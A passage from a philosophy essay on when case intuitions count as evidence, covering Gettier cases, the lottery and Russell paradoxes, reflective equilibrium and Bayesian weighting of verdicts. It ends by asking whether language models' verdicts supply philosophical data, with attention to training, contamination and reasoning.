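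That is fair, but a philosopher who has both intuitions cannot cite one as a datum and ignore the other. She needs an argument for preferring one, beyond the intuition itself.

### Stability and truth

In Pollock's terms, a finding that verdicts vary with irrelevant factors is an undercutting defeater. If a later study shows that the variation was never there, the verdict regains whatever support it had before. Someone who accepts phenomenal conservatism can again say that the verdict's seeming true gives some reason to believe it, but someone who never saw why such verdicts should be reliable has no new reason to think they are.

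A stable judgment can be false. In one question from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents seems right to almost everybody, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. The wrong answer attracts people so reliably that psychologists use the question as a test. We can find this error with arithmetic, but, as Cummins complained, nobody has an independent way to check verdicts about knowledge.

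Agreement can still be evidence of truth, depending on where people's errors come from. If 101 people judge a case independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But asking more people adds no evidence if they all make the same mistake for the same reason. When people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States agree about Gettier cases, this counts against the idea that the verdict is a Western habit. They could still share a mistake that comes from how human minds work, such as confusing luck with ignorance.

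Agreement is stronger evidence for a theory of people's concepts. If people in many countries refuse to call a lucky true belief knowledge, their concepts are probably alike in that respect. Even a mistake that everyone naturally makes might be part of the shared concept, and it would then be hard to say in what sense it was a mistake. Whether the agreement tells us about knowledge itself depends on whether our concept settles what knowledge is, as with bachelorhood, or knowledge has a nature that our concept could get wrong, as with lead, and surveys cannot settle which is true.

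Widely shared conflicts between intuitions are also useful to philosophers. Knobe argues that philosophers often use intuitions to show that there is a problem: it seems that P, it seems that Q, and P and Q cannot both be true. This argument doesn't require either intuition to be true. If most people feel the conflict, the problem is probably not a quirk of the philosopher who noticed it.

Sometimes people's answers suggest a solution. When researchers described a case like the woman singing at midnight, participants tended to agree both that she broke the rule in a narrow sense and that she did not *truly* break it. The ship puzzle is harder. If the repaired ship and the ship built from the old planks are both the original, then by the logic of identity they are one ship. But they are two, since they could sail in opposite directions. So either "the same ship" has two senses, or at least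 one of the intuitions that most participants endorsed is false, even if people in many countries share it.

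## When data should give way to theory

If two widely shared intuitions conflict, as they may in the ship puzzle, at least one of them is false. This is one reason nearly everyone who relies on philosophical data treats them as defeasible. On Huemer's principle, a seeming justifies a belief only while nothing counts against it, and Williamson, who counts only known truths as evidence, accepts that people can mistake a falsehood for evidence. Philosophers disagree about how much it takes to overturn a datum and whether a theory's simplicity can help.

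### A truism that logic refuted

The truism that every condition determines a set is false, though it once seemed obvious. The set was supposed to contain exactly the things that meet the condition. "Is a teacup" determines the set of teacups, and "is a teacup and is not a teacup" determines the empty set, which has no members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*, Bertrand Russell found an exception in 1901, the condition of not being a member of itself. The set of teacups meets this condition, because a set is not a teacup. But a set of everything that meets it would be a member of itself if and only if it were not, so there is no such set. This is why Bealer does not believe the truism, even though it still seems true to him.

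Russell wrote to the German logician Gottlob Frege about the paradox in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's life's work on the foundations of arithmetic was in press. One of Frege's axioms implied the truism. Frege conceded that the axiom was false and hurriedly wrote an appendix about the problem.

The usual repair, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is to let a condition pick out members only from a set that already exists. Given any set S, there is a set of those members of S that are not members of themselves, and the only consequence is that this new set is not in S. It follows that no set contains everything, so the repair also requires giving up a second plausible claim, that some set does, which Russell had been convinced was true.

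This refutation derives a contradiction from the truism by logic alone, using the same reasoning that shows that no village has a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves. A defender of the truism therefore has to reject some of that logic, whereas arguments against other truisms nearly always have a further premise that a defender can reject.

Many other convictions have turned out to be false. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, mentions experiments in which people judged that two things were more likely to be true together than one of them was alone. He adds that slavery seemed acceptable to many people for thousands of years, and that people once thought whales were fish. In his view, they could have corrected the mistake about whales without learning anything new about whales, just by learning enough about fish to discover that living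 in water was not the most important thing most fish had in common.

### The lottery paradox

Sometimes we can prove that one of several plausible claims is false without being able to tell which. In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg described a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* sets out the puzzle with a threshold of 0.99 for what is very likely. It arises from three principles, which Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, also identifies as its source:

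1. It is rational to accept any statement that is very likely to be true.
2. If it is rational to accept each of two statements, it is rational to accept them both together.
3. It is never rational to accept a contradiction.

The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so by the first principle it is rational to accept that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. Applying the second principle 999 times, we find that it is rational to accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But we also know that one will win, so it is rational to accept a contradiction, which the third principle forbids.

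The probability that the first n tickets will all lose is 1 − n/1,000. For nine tickets this is 0.991, but for ten it is 0.99, which is not above the threshold. So the second principle soon leads us to accept statements that the first principle doesn't support. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't help, because the same problem arises with a lottery of 20,000 tickets.

Kyburg gave up the second principle. On his view, it is rational to accept that each ticket will lose and also that one of them will win. Similarly, a careful historian can believe every sentence in her book and still expect it to contain a mistake somewhere. Others give up the first principle, because it seems that nobody knows their ticket will lose until the draw has taken place. But people do seem to learn the winning number from a newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint is greater than one in a thousand. Every principle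 we could reject seemed true, and we need a theory of rational belief to work out which one we lose least by rejecting.

Weatherson gives an example about knowledge itself. Each of the following seems true to many people:

1. Two people with the same evidence know the same things.
2. We know many things about the world around us.
3. Some possible victims of massive deception have the same evidence as we do, but few of their beliefs about the world are true.
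4. Whatever is known is true.

Suppose I know there is a tree outside. The first and third claims imply that a victim with my evidence knows this too. But there is no tree outside the victim's window, so the fourth claim implies that the victim does not know it. At least one of the four claims must therefore be false, and one of them is the truism that only truths can be known.

### Reflective equilibrium

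The best-known method for resolving such conflicts comes from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), a book about reasoning from past to future. Goodman said that we justify a rule of inference by showing that it fits the inferences we accept, and justify an inference by showing that it fits our rules. He thought this circle was harmless. On his view, we amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend.

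John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium. Based on the account by Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Collect considered judgments, which are those people make with confidence when they are informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer.
2. Look for principles that account for these judgments and extend to new cases.
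3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them.
4. Examine rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology and economics. Make further revisions in response.
5. Stop when everything fits together, and start again if a new case or argument disturbs the fit.

The result is a *narrow* equilibrium if the philosopher only finds principles that match the initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. Rawls preferred a *wide* equilibrium, which includes the fourth step and allows even the firmest judgments to change. He did not think anyone could reach it, because that would require considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument.

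When a principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case, we can revise either one. Suppose someone believes that people must always keep their promises, but also judges that she should miss a lunch appointment to take an injured stranger to hospital. She will probably add an exception to the principle. But people also tend to judge it worse to ignore suffering in plain sight than equal suffering out of sight. The philosopher Peter Unger argued that how conspicuous suffering is makes no moral difference, so we should stop trusting these judgments.

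Other theories can support a principle only if they have some support of their own. In Knight's example, someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice that says so. She then claims that two other theories support the principle: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. But if she believes the second theory only because she is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, she has counted one judgment twice. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version of the method, therefore required that these theories rest at least partly on judgments other than those that support the principle.

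Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object that the method of reflective equilibrium can lead to coherent moral views that rest on terrible judgments. Someone who is informed, calm, disinterested and confident might judge that people are morally required to kill at random. Rawls's conditions do not exclude this judgment, because they concern only how people judge, not what they judge. The person can then adjust their other moral views to fit it.

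Knight replies that the method's justifying power comes mainly from the process of reflection, in which the judgment is tested against rival principles and arguments. Excluding the judgment at the start would mean settling moral questions before examining them. Knight compares a killer who still believes it at the end to a scientist with a fixed commitment to creationism, whose unreasonable conclusions don't discredit scientific procedure. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a creationist has to deal with rocks and fossils that are there whatever he thinks. In reflective equilibrium, as Knight says, principles and theories have no influence unless the person comes to accept them, so nothing can correct the killer unless it first seems right to him.

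The method therefore needs starting points that have some credibility of their own. Some of its defenders accept this, including Baumberger and Brun, who require that enough of a person's final commitments be credible to some degree independently of how well they fit together. This requirement answers Kelly and McGrath, but reflective equilibrium then tells us only what to do with data that already have some weight, and cannot explain why they deserve it.

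### Whether a simple theory can survive Gettier

Weatherson notices that philosophers treat counterexamples differently in different fields. Many people find it clear that the surgeon must not kill the visitor for organs, yet utilitarianism, which seems to permit it, still has defenders. The justified-true-belief theory of knowledge, by contrast, lost most of its support because of cases like Smith's. Weatherson thinks specialists on knowledge and causation are usually the ones making a mistake. He grants that Smith seems not to know, but argues that the justified-true-belief theory may still be true.

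He judges philosophical theories by four tests:

1. A theory should conflict with as few intuitions as possible. Conflicts with strong intuitions matter most, and conflicts over fantastic cases matter less. Explaining why a false intuition seems true also reduces the damage.
2. It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences. For example, a theory of good decisions should not make the best choice depend on how somebody happens to describe the options.
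3. It should pick out something theoretically significant, and do so in significant terms.
4. It should be simple.

The first test excludes absurd theories, such as the theory that everyone knows every truth. The justified-true-belief theory also does badly on this test, but Weatherson argues that it does better than its rivals on the other three. Under Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's method, by contrast, simplicity can only break ties, so it could not make up for a wrong verdict on Smith.

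An obvious objection is that "know" means whatever our use of it makes it mean. If Weatherson persuaded everyone to say that Smith knows, he would have changed the word's meaning, not corrected a mistake. He answers with a version of Lewis's idea of reference magnets, on which a word refers to the property that best combines fitting people's use of it with being *natural*, meaning that it marks a real division in the world. He says that people who called whales fish were using "fish" with its ordinary meaning and said something false. He thinks decades of failed definitions suggest that few natural properties are close to our use of "know", so we could change our use a good deal and still refer to the same property.

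Weatherson ends with a reply that Peter Klein suggested to him. In some justified true beliefs, the justification is connected to the truth, while in others, like Smith's, the two go together by coincidence. If so, justified true belief may be like jade, which turned out to be two minerals. It would not be a natural category, so there would be no reason to overrule intuition for its sake. Weatherson finds this argument compelling, at least at first sight, and says that philosophers should use counterexamples in this way. This seems better than just counting the verdict on Smith against the theory, because it explains what the theory gets wrong. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines Weatherson's defence of the theory and offers a new one, but still concludes that the theory is false.

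Even if Weatherson is wrong about knowledge, trying to satisfy every intuition is risky. In the chapter *Heuristics*, Williamson (2023) compares misleading cases to fool's gold and calls them "fool's counterexamples". The next chapter, *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson 2023), discusses error-fragility, the weakness of a method that a single error can ruin. A philosopher who abandons a theory at its first counterexample will abandon a true theory as soon as one verdict against it is false.

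The other danger is overfitting. If ten measurements lie roughly on a straight line, some complicated curve will pass through all ten exactly, but it will usually predict the eleventh worse than the line does, because it also fits the errors in the measurements. A philosopher can overfit a definition of knowledge in the same way, by adding a clause for each awkward case. If twenty verdicts about cases each have an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all twenty are true is only about 36%, so a definition that fits them all probably fits at least one mistake.

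### Data that outweigh any argument

Some philosophers think that no theory could justify rejecting certain data. They follow G. E. Moore, who held that he was more certain of having hands than of any philosopher's reasons for doubting it. Thomas Kelly's *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?* (2005) examines David Lewis's notion of a *Moorean fact*, something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it.

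Consider this sceptical argument:

1. I do not know that I am not the victim of a perfect deception.
2. If I do not know that, I do not know that I have hands.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

Suppose I am 99% confident that I know I have hands. The premises together imply that I don't know this, so I cannot consistently be more than 1% confident that both are true. At least one must then have a probability of no more than about 50%. I can reasonably reject the argument even if I can't say which premise is false.

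The sceptic will reply that I should have lowered my confidence when I heard the argument. Kelly asks when it is reasonable to resist an argument in which one can find no flaw, and when it is dogmatic. He favours keeping judgments about particular cases when general principles conflict with them. This is a sensible default, because a general principle covers countless cases that nobody has considered and so has many more chances to be false. Lewis went further. In a passage quoted in Kelly's *Common Sense as Evidence*, he says that it is not philosophy's business to undermine people's existing opinions "to any great extent". Lewis later defended the theory that other possible worlds are as real as our own.

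The main argument in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* starts from the fact that science has overturned common sense, for instance about whether the earth moves. Scientists' arguments depend on philosophical assumptions, such as that we should prefer simpler explanations. If such an argument succeeds, these assumptions must be more credible than the common-sense belief it overturns. A purely philosophical argument could have equally credible premises, so it could succeed too. This is a good reply to the view that philosophy can never overturn common sense, but it doesn't show that the sceptic's premises are that credible. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also concludes that Kelly's criticism of scepticism fails.

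The verdict on Smith has much weaker support than the belief that one has hands, which people confirm by sight, touch and use every day. Most verdicts on philosophical cases are probably similar. Being sure of a claim is also not enough reason to keep it when it conflicts with theory. Russell was sure that some set contains everything, but on the usual answer to his paradox, no such set exists.

### How much a verdict should count

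A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that a theory has a 70% chance of being true, and that its only rival gives the opposite verdict on some case. A judge who is right about such cases 80% of the time then gives the verdict that conflicts with the theory. There are two ways this could have happened:

- The theory is true and the judge is wrong, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.
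- The theory is false and the judge is right, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

The probability that the theory is true is now 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37. One verdict has made the theory less likely than not but has not refuted it. A theory that started at 0.9 would fall only to about 0.69. After one contrary verdict, a theory remains more likely true than false only if its starting probability was higher than the judge's reliability. Few philosophical theories deserve to start above 0.8, so a single verdict of this quality usually makes a theory doubtful.

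If more judges reject the theory and their errors are independent, its probability falls quickly, from 0.7 to about 0.13 after two contrary verdicts and 0.04 after three. But judges may share an error. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some feature of human minds makes everybody reject the theory whether or not it is true. Then the probability that all the judges reject it is at least 0.1 if the theory is true and at most 1 if it is false. So their agreement can multiply the odds against the theory by at most 1/0.1 = 10, no matter how many judges there are.

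The theory that started at 0.7 had odds of 3 to 7 against it. Agreement can multiply these odds by at most 10, to 30 to 7, so the theory's probability can't fall below about 0.19. A theory that started at 0.95 can't fall below about 0.66. The effect is smaller with judges who are right 80% of the time. Three agreeing judges multiply the odds against the theory by about 5, but ten multiply them by only about 2. Ten independent judges of this quality would all be right only about 11% of the time, so their unanimity is a sign of a shared error. Real surveys nearly always include dissenters, but the limit of 10 still applies if the shared error would produce the same split between answers as the truth would.

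Once many people agree about a case, surveying more of them achieves little, and looking for an error they might share is more useful. If research reduced the probability of a shared error from 10% to 1%, the limit on the strength of their evidence would rise from 10 to 100. In Smith's case, the first error to look for is confusing luck with ignorance. Nobody knows the actual figures for reliability or shared error, as Cummins's complaint about calibration implies. The sceptic about hands in effect proposes a shared error that no further investigation could expose, and Mooreans refuse to give it a probability anywhere near 10%.

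### When the aim is to improve a concept

So far the aim has been to find out what knowledge is, or what our concept of it covers. Some philosophers instead want to improve our concepts, a project called *conceptual engineering*. David Plunkett and Herman Cappelen doubt that case judgments can help much with this. By asking whether we would call something knowledge, we can at best learn which concept we have, not which one we should have.

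Andow (2020), in *Intuitions about cases as evidence (for how we should think)*, replies that a case can show us what we want a concept to do. One of his examples is Antti Kauppinen's story of Tom, who thinks he should accept five units of unpleasantness this week to help others. Each hour at a soup kitchen causes him one unit, so he plans to work five. But Tom counts past pain as only a fifth as bad as future pain. As his shift ends, he calculates that he has accepted only one unit and must work four more hours. After those he still falls short, and so on. On the usual reading, Tom's behaviour seems irrational, and this is evidence against theories that imply it is rational. On Andow's reading, the story helps us see that we have no use for a concept of rationality that applies to Tom.

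Andow took one case from nearly every article in single issues of two journals, and he argues that his reading fits philosophers' practice just as well as the usual reading does. He does not claim to have shown that the projects he describes are worth pursuing.

If we are describing knowledge and Smith lacks it, a theory that implies he has it is false. If we are designing a concept, the same theory proposes one that misses a distinction we may want, and we can accept this if the concept has enough other advantages. Simplicity, which Weatherson had to connect to truth through a theory of meaning, now counts directly in a theory's favor, because a simple concept is easier to learn and use. The verdict on Smith still has some weight, because people rely on those who know, and Smith would have been wrong if he had happened to have nine coins in his pocket. The verdict that whales are fish has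 almost no weight in zoology, because zoologists have little use for a category that includes both whales and herring.

Conceptual engineers also risk changing the subject. Weatherson asks why anyone should care if a philosopher says that Smith really knows, but adds that she doesn't mean what everyone else means by "knows". An engineer can answer by showing what the new concept is good for. The intuitions that guide the design need the same defence, because people can want a distinction for bad reasons. Weatherson borrows from Cummins the example of a child who says that it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys. The child understands the word "fair" well enough, and his intuition shows how he wants to use it, but that gives the rest of us no reason to use it that way.

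## Whether a language model has philosophical data

The boy who thinks it unfair for girls to get as much as boys learned the word "fair" from the people around him, and probably learned some of their opinions too. A language model learns from far more people than any child meets, but only through what they wrote. Whether this gives it philosophical data depends on what the model learns from that writing and on which account of evidence is right.

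### What each stage of training passes on

A language model is a network of simple computing units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages in making a chatbot such as ChatGPT. In the first, pretraining, the network receives text split into words or parts of words and assigns a probability to each one that could come next. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" a high probability. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over as many as trillions of words from websites, books and articles. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions.

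The training text records how people use "know" outside philosophy, including how they take the word back when they turn out to be wrong. It also contains reports of intuitions, such as "it seems clear that Smith does not know", and published philosophy, including discussions of Gettier's paper. The algorithm treats all of this as text to predict, so a base model need not favour any one opinion. It can continue either a Kantian's essay or a utilitarian's in keeping with the author's views.

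Post-training narrows this range. Developers train the base model on examples of questions with good answers. Then people rank the model's answers to the same question, and further training adjusts the weights to favour the kind they prefer, usually answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. A chatbot's verdicts may therefore reflect the preferences of the people who wrote the examples and ranked the answers, or of the company that instructed them.

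*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) takes a precaution against such trained answers. A question that opens with "You know the Trolley Problem" might trigger one, so another version describes the runaway trolley, the lever and the people on the tracks without naming the problem. Giving the same case to a base model and to the chatbot built from it would also help show which stage of training a verdict came from.

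### Inherited intuitions

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions because they learn from human text. Current models already agree, for instance, that pointless intense pain is bad.

This is part of a wider argument by analogy. Bentham's Bulldog says that people know many things nobody can check, such as that stars go on existing after they recede beyond the visible universe. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for being right about philosophy, so their philosophical knowledge is a by-product of more general abilities. Developers aim at clear thinking more directly, so AI systems should eventually do better than people. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right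 answers to important moral questions.

The analogy assumes that many human intuitions amount to knowledge, which Cummins and Harman doubted. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that reasoning might only make a thinker's beliefs more coherent, in which case a thinker with wrong starting points would stay wrong. Whether a model's beliefs are right would then depend heavily on the starting points it gets from people's writing.

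"Picking up" an intuition can mean coming to have it or only learning to report it. A boy who picks up his mother's fear of dogs is afraid of dogs, but if he picks up her war stories, he can tell them accurately without remembering any war. A model's agreement that pointless pain is bad could be either kind. Post-training alone could also produce this agreement, since hardly anyone ranking answers would prefer one that disagreed.

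### Data that may need experience

Bentham's Bulldog considers the objection that an AI system that cannot feel pleasure or pain might be unable to see that pain is undesirable. One reply is that the system could still mirror the judgments of reflective people. The other is that if moral insight requires consciousness, we should build conscious AI systems and let them do the moral reflection.

A few people are born unable to feel bodily pain. A woman with this condition can know that pain is bad, because she has seen what it does to others and believes what they tell her. But if ten people describe their pain to her and she passes this on to a friend, the friend still has only ten witnesses. A model that mirrors human judgments can likewise give the right answer without adding any evidence for it. A conscious system could add evidence, but we would have to know that it was conscious, and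 a model trained on human descriptions of pain could describe pain vividly whether or not it felt any.

The objection applies to only some philosophical data, such as the badness of pain and perhaps Block's verdict on the citizens of China. It hardly applies to the judgment that Smith lacks knowledge, which requires some grasp of evidence, coincidence and job applications but no particular feeling.

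### Second-hand reports

Perhaps a model's verdict only repeats what people have already said. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, hold that language models are cultural technologies whose words inherit their meaning from human text. Their claim is about meaning, and they allow that a model may have intentions of its own, since it can introduce names for things it has just made. But a similar point applies to evidence. If a model's verdict only repeats human judgments, it may be a useful guide to them, but it is not additional evidence.

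In the earlier calculation, two independent contrary verdicts lowered a theory's probability from 0.7 to about 0.37 and then to about 0.13. Suppose instead that the second judge is a model that has a 90% chance of repeating the first verdict, which is in its training text, and otherwise reaches its verdict independently. Its agreement then lowers the probability only from about 0.37 to about 0.35.

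Disagreement from the same model would be much stronger evidence. On these assumptions, the model departs from the published verdict only when it has judged the case for itself, so its disagreement counts as much as an independent judge's and brings the theory's probability back to 0.7. Philosophers would then learn more from a model's disagreement with the literature than from its agreement. In practice, a contrary answer might also come from the preferences that shaped the model's post-training, so philosophers would need to examine it more closely before giving it that much weight.

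### Artificial intuitions

The preprint *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* suggests studying language models' responses to thought experiments because they might be better than people's, without expecting them to resemble or predict people's. It calls this research "non-predictive". Human participants misunderstand stories and react to irrelevant details, and the preprint argues that models may soon overcome both faults.

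The preprint's experiment, on free will and determinism, only partly supports this hope. The models understood the deterministic scenarios better than human participants did, but framing and question order strongly affected their answers. The preprint concludes that artificial intuitions need substantial technical improvement before they can replace human ones.

Better comprehension would be an advantage, since some disagreement in surveys probably comes from misreading. But a judge can understand a story perfectly and still be wrong about free will. To show that a model's verdicts were better, we would need to compare them with the truth, which is the check Cummins found missing for human intuitions. Stability would not be enough, because a program that answers "no" to every question is also stable. On Goldman's view, a model's verdicts could at most reveal the model's own concepts, which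 might not be ours.

### Judgments at scale

AI systems could also change philosophy without having any intuitions. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, predicts that they will drive a significant part of research and make philosophy capital-intensive, because better results will require more computing power. He says there are so far no well-documented cases of AI systems solving philosophical problems. But a question in metaphysics often depends on issues in semantics, epistemology or physics, and AI systems can search all these debates at once. They can also translate published theories into formal languages and use software to construct counterexamples.

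Strohmaier considers fields such as decision theory and formal epistemology among the most promising, because they allow verification. One can show that a set of axioms does not imply a principle by describing a situation in which the axioms hold and the principle fails, and anyone can check the description. By contrast, a system could write ten thousand stories like Gettier's, designed to meet the three conditions of the justified-true-belief theory, but none would count against the theory until someone judged that the person in it lacked knowledge.

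Strohmaier expects AI systems to help establish which positions in the less formal parts of philosophy can reach a rational equilibrium. They would try out thousands of options and many ways of aggregating the judgments recorded in the philosophical literature or in human text generally. The data would still be human judgments, so more computing power would allow more theories and comparisons but add no new data. The plan therefore avoids most doubts about artificial intuitions but still faces all the doubts about human ones. If the people who wrote the literature share an error, a more thorough search for a coherent position may well preserve it.

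### Whether anything seems true to a model

If intuitions are evidence because they are states in which something seems true, a model has such evidence only if things seem true to it. For Bealer, an intuition is a conscious episode, so a model without consciousness would have none. Sosa requires only that competence produce an attraction to a proposition, which might happen in an unconscious system. On either account, a model's statement "it seems to me that Smith does not know" is weak evidence that it has an intuition, since it can produce those words just because people often write such things.

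Researchers have instead tried using probes, which are simple programs trained to read a feature from a network's internal activity. Millière and Buckner describe experiments from 2024 in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a network represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of their training statements. They had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. Models may still have internal states that represent statements as true, but these probes had not found them.

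Even if things seem true to a model, phenomenal conservatism gives only the model justification for believing them. A philosopher who reads the model's answer needs some reason to think the model reliable, just as they would if they heard about a stranger's intuition.

### Competence with concepts

Researchers can test more directly whether a model is competent with a concept. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability. Performance is only defeasible evidence of competence, because a system can get the right answer by a shortcut.

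The evidence is strongest for competence in grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", modern models can recognise that the subject is "keys" and favour "are", whereas a model that relied on the nearest noun would continue with "is". In a 2025 experiment, models trained only on sentences whose verbs came right next to their subjects still made the two agree when many words separated them. There is also evidence of competence with logical concepts. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments in which models worked out hidden rules from examples and revised their guesses. The models matched how people learn such rules better than programs with built-in logical concepts did.

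Competence with "know" is harder to establish. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning comes from its inferential connections with other concepts. Text provides plenty of evidence about these connections. For example, writers who say that Ann knows something go on to treat it as true. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that models learn meanings in this way. Millière and Buckner answer that it remains unclear whether correlations between words amount to inferences or only imitate them.

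Other philosophers rely on Kripke's idea that speakers pass a name's reference on to one another. A model's word "knowledge" might then refer to knowledge because its training text came from people who used the word for that. This does little to support the model's judgment about Smith, because Kripke's cases, such as Gödel and Schmidt, show that people can refer to things they are ignorant or mistaken about. A model could likewise refer to knowledge and still be a poor judge of who has it.

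Ryle trusted everyday speakers because daily life corrects them. Pretraining also corrects a model many times, but it checks the model's predictions against the next word somebody wrote, not against the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training goes further, because people favour factually accurate answers and so select internal states that track the world. That is plausible for questions such as when a shop opens. But when the question is whether Smith knows, the people ranking the answers can check them only against their own verdicts.

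### Association and reasons

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. Gottlieb and colleagues first reject Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang's argument that language models do not think because, if they did, they would have to be rational and would not be. They reply that someone who reasons badly still reasons.

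Their own test relies on how a transition between thoughts can change. An inference responds to reasons, while an association responds only to conditioning. Someone who has vomited after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, will feel sick at its smell even after learning that poison was to blame. *Extinction* can weaken such a link by repeatedly presenting one thing without the other, as when a dog hears a bell without getting food until it stops salivating at the sound. *Counterconditioning* attaches an opposite value to the link, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing a language model:

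- More pretraining works like extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously", and further training on Wikipedia will weaken this habit.
- Training on human ratings works like counterconditioning. If raters keep giving a low score to "that's a stupid question", the model will stop producing it.
- Changing the temperature, a setting for how randomly the model picks its words, changes the answers without acting on any particular transition, so it shows nothing either way.
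- Talking to the model looks like giving it reasons, but its weights stay fixed during a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that any beliefs it has are in its weights, so nothing a user tells it can become a belief, and therefore nothing can become a reason on which it acts.

If this is right, a model's verdict on Smith is a link between one kind of story and one kind of answer. The model could give verdicts, but if a user described a defeater, that could not be the model's reason for withdrawing its verdict.

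The step about conversation is the weakest. A person with severe amnesia who cannot form lasting memories may still change her mind when a friend shows her the evidence, before forgetting the exchange. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgments as thoughts alongside standing beliefs, so it is unclear why a reason has to be in the weights before it can influence a model. Mathematical work is also evidence against their view. Strohmaier mentions AI models that disproved a long-standing conjecture in discrete geometry, and the steps of a proof have to follow from earlier ones. Gottlieb and colleagues answer that an ability can involve inference even if the person or model that has it makes no inferences, just as a person simply sees what is in front of her while her visual system works out what it is. But then no achievement, however impressive, would be evidence that a model reasons.

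A language model's verdicts would not be worthless just because they came from association, since human verdicts on cases may be quick and automatic too. For a single verdict, it matters more whether the model's associations between stories and answers match the difference between knowledge and lucky belief.

### Usage and known facts

If philosophical data are facts about usage, questions about a model's mind matter much less. According to *what are the data of philosophical thought experiments*, thought experiments collect data about what we are inclined to say, and our beliefs about these inclinations are usually harder to dispute than our beliefs about the imagined situation. If the data are of this kind, a model's verdict is an estimate of what speakers would say, and it can be a good one whether or not the model thinks.

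A base model can also help with phrases that never appear in a corpus, because it assigns a probability to any sentence. We could compare the probability of "but it may be closed" after "I know the shop is open" and after "I believe the shop is open". A much lower probability after "know" would suggest that people avoid the combination, but we still could not tell whether the sentence is false or only odd, which is Grice's question. The training text also mixes philosophers' remarks about "know" with everyone else's, which could distort the estimate.

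Williamson instead holds that one's evidence is whatever one knows. If a model knows that Smith lacks knowledge, that fact is part of its evidence, even if it learned the fact from a textbook. People also learn most of what they know from others. On most views knowing requires believing, and philosophers disagree about whether models believe anything. Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that since models plainly answer questions, we should credit them with the beliefs that answering presupposes. But knowledge that comes from a textbook cannot help anyone check the textbook. A student who learns from an atlas that Canberra is the capital of Australia knows it, but her knowledge gives the publisher no further reason to trust the atlas.

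### Recall and judgment

AI researchers call a test contaminated when its questions, or very similar ones, appear in a model's training text. Gettier's case is an extreme example, because philosophers have discussed it in print since 1963 and have nearly always given the same verdict.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) measured the effect of familiar wording on six models by giving them exam questions in the original wording, in paraphrase and by indirect reference. Most models did worse as the wording moved further from the original. Scores fell most in law and ethics, by an average of about 20 percentage points from the original wording to indirect reference.

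Rewording the story does not solve the problem, because a model may have trained on other rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Olmo 3, on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. The duplicates matched the questions in content but not in wording. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, though the model scored near chance on those. Even at a realistic rate of 4 duplicates in 10,000 training items, scores on the remaining MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points.

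Gettier cases are similar. There are hundreds of them, involving stopped clocks, stolen cars and misleading witnesses, and most end with the verdict that the person does not know. A model could learn to give this verdict to any story with the right structure, so a new Gettier story is not a clean test either.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a better way to separate recall from reasoning, which it applies to mathematics questions. A model that has memorised an answer will tend to repeat it after a small edit that changes the meaning of the question. A model that reasons will change its answer after such an edit and keep it after a paraphrase. The same procedure would work for Smith:

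| Version of the story | Answer from recall | Answer from judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Gettier's own wording | Does not know | Does not know |
| New names and setting, same structure | May change | Does not know |
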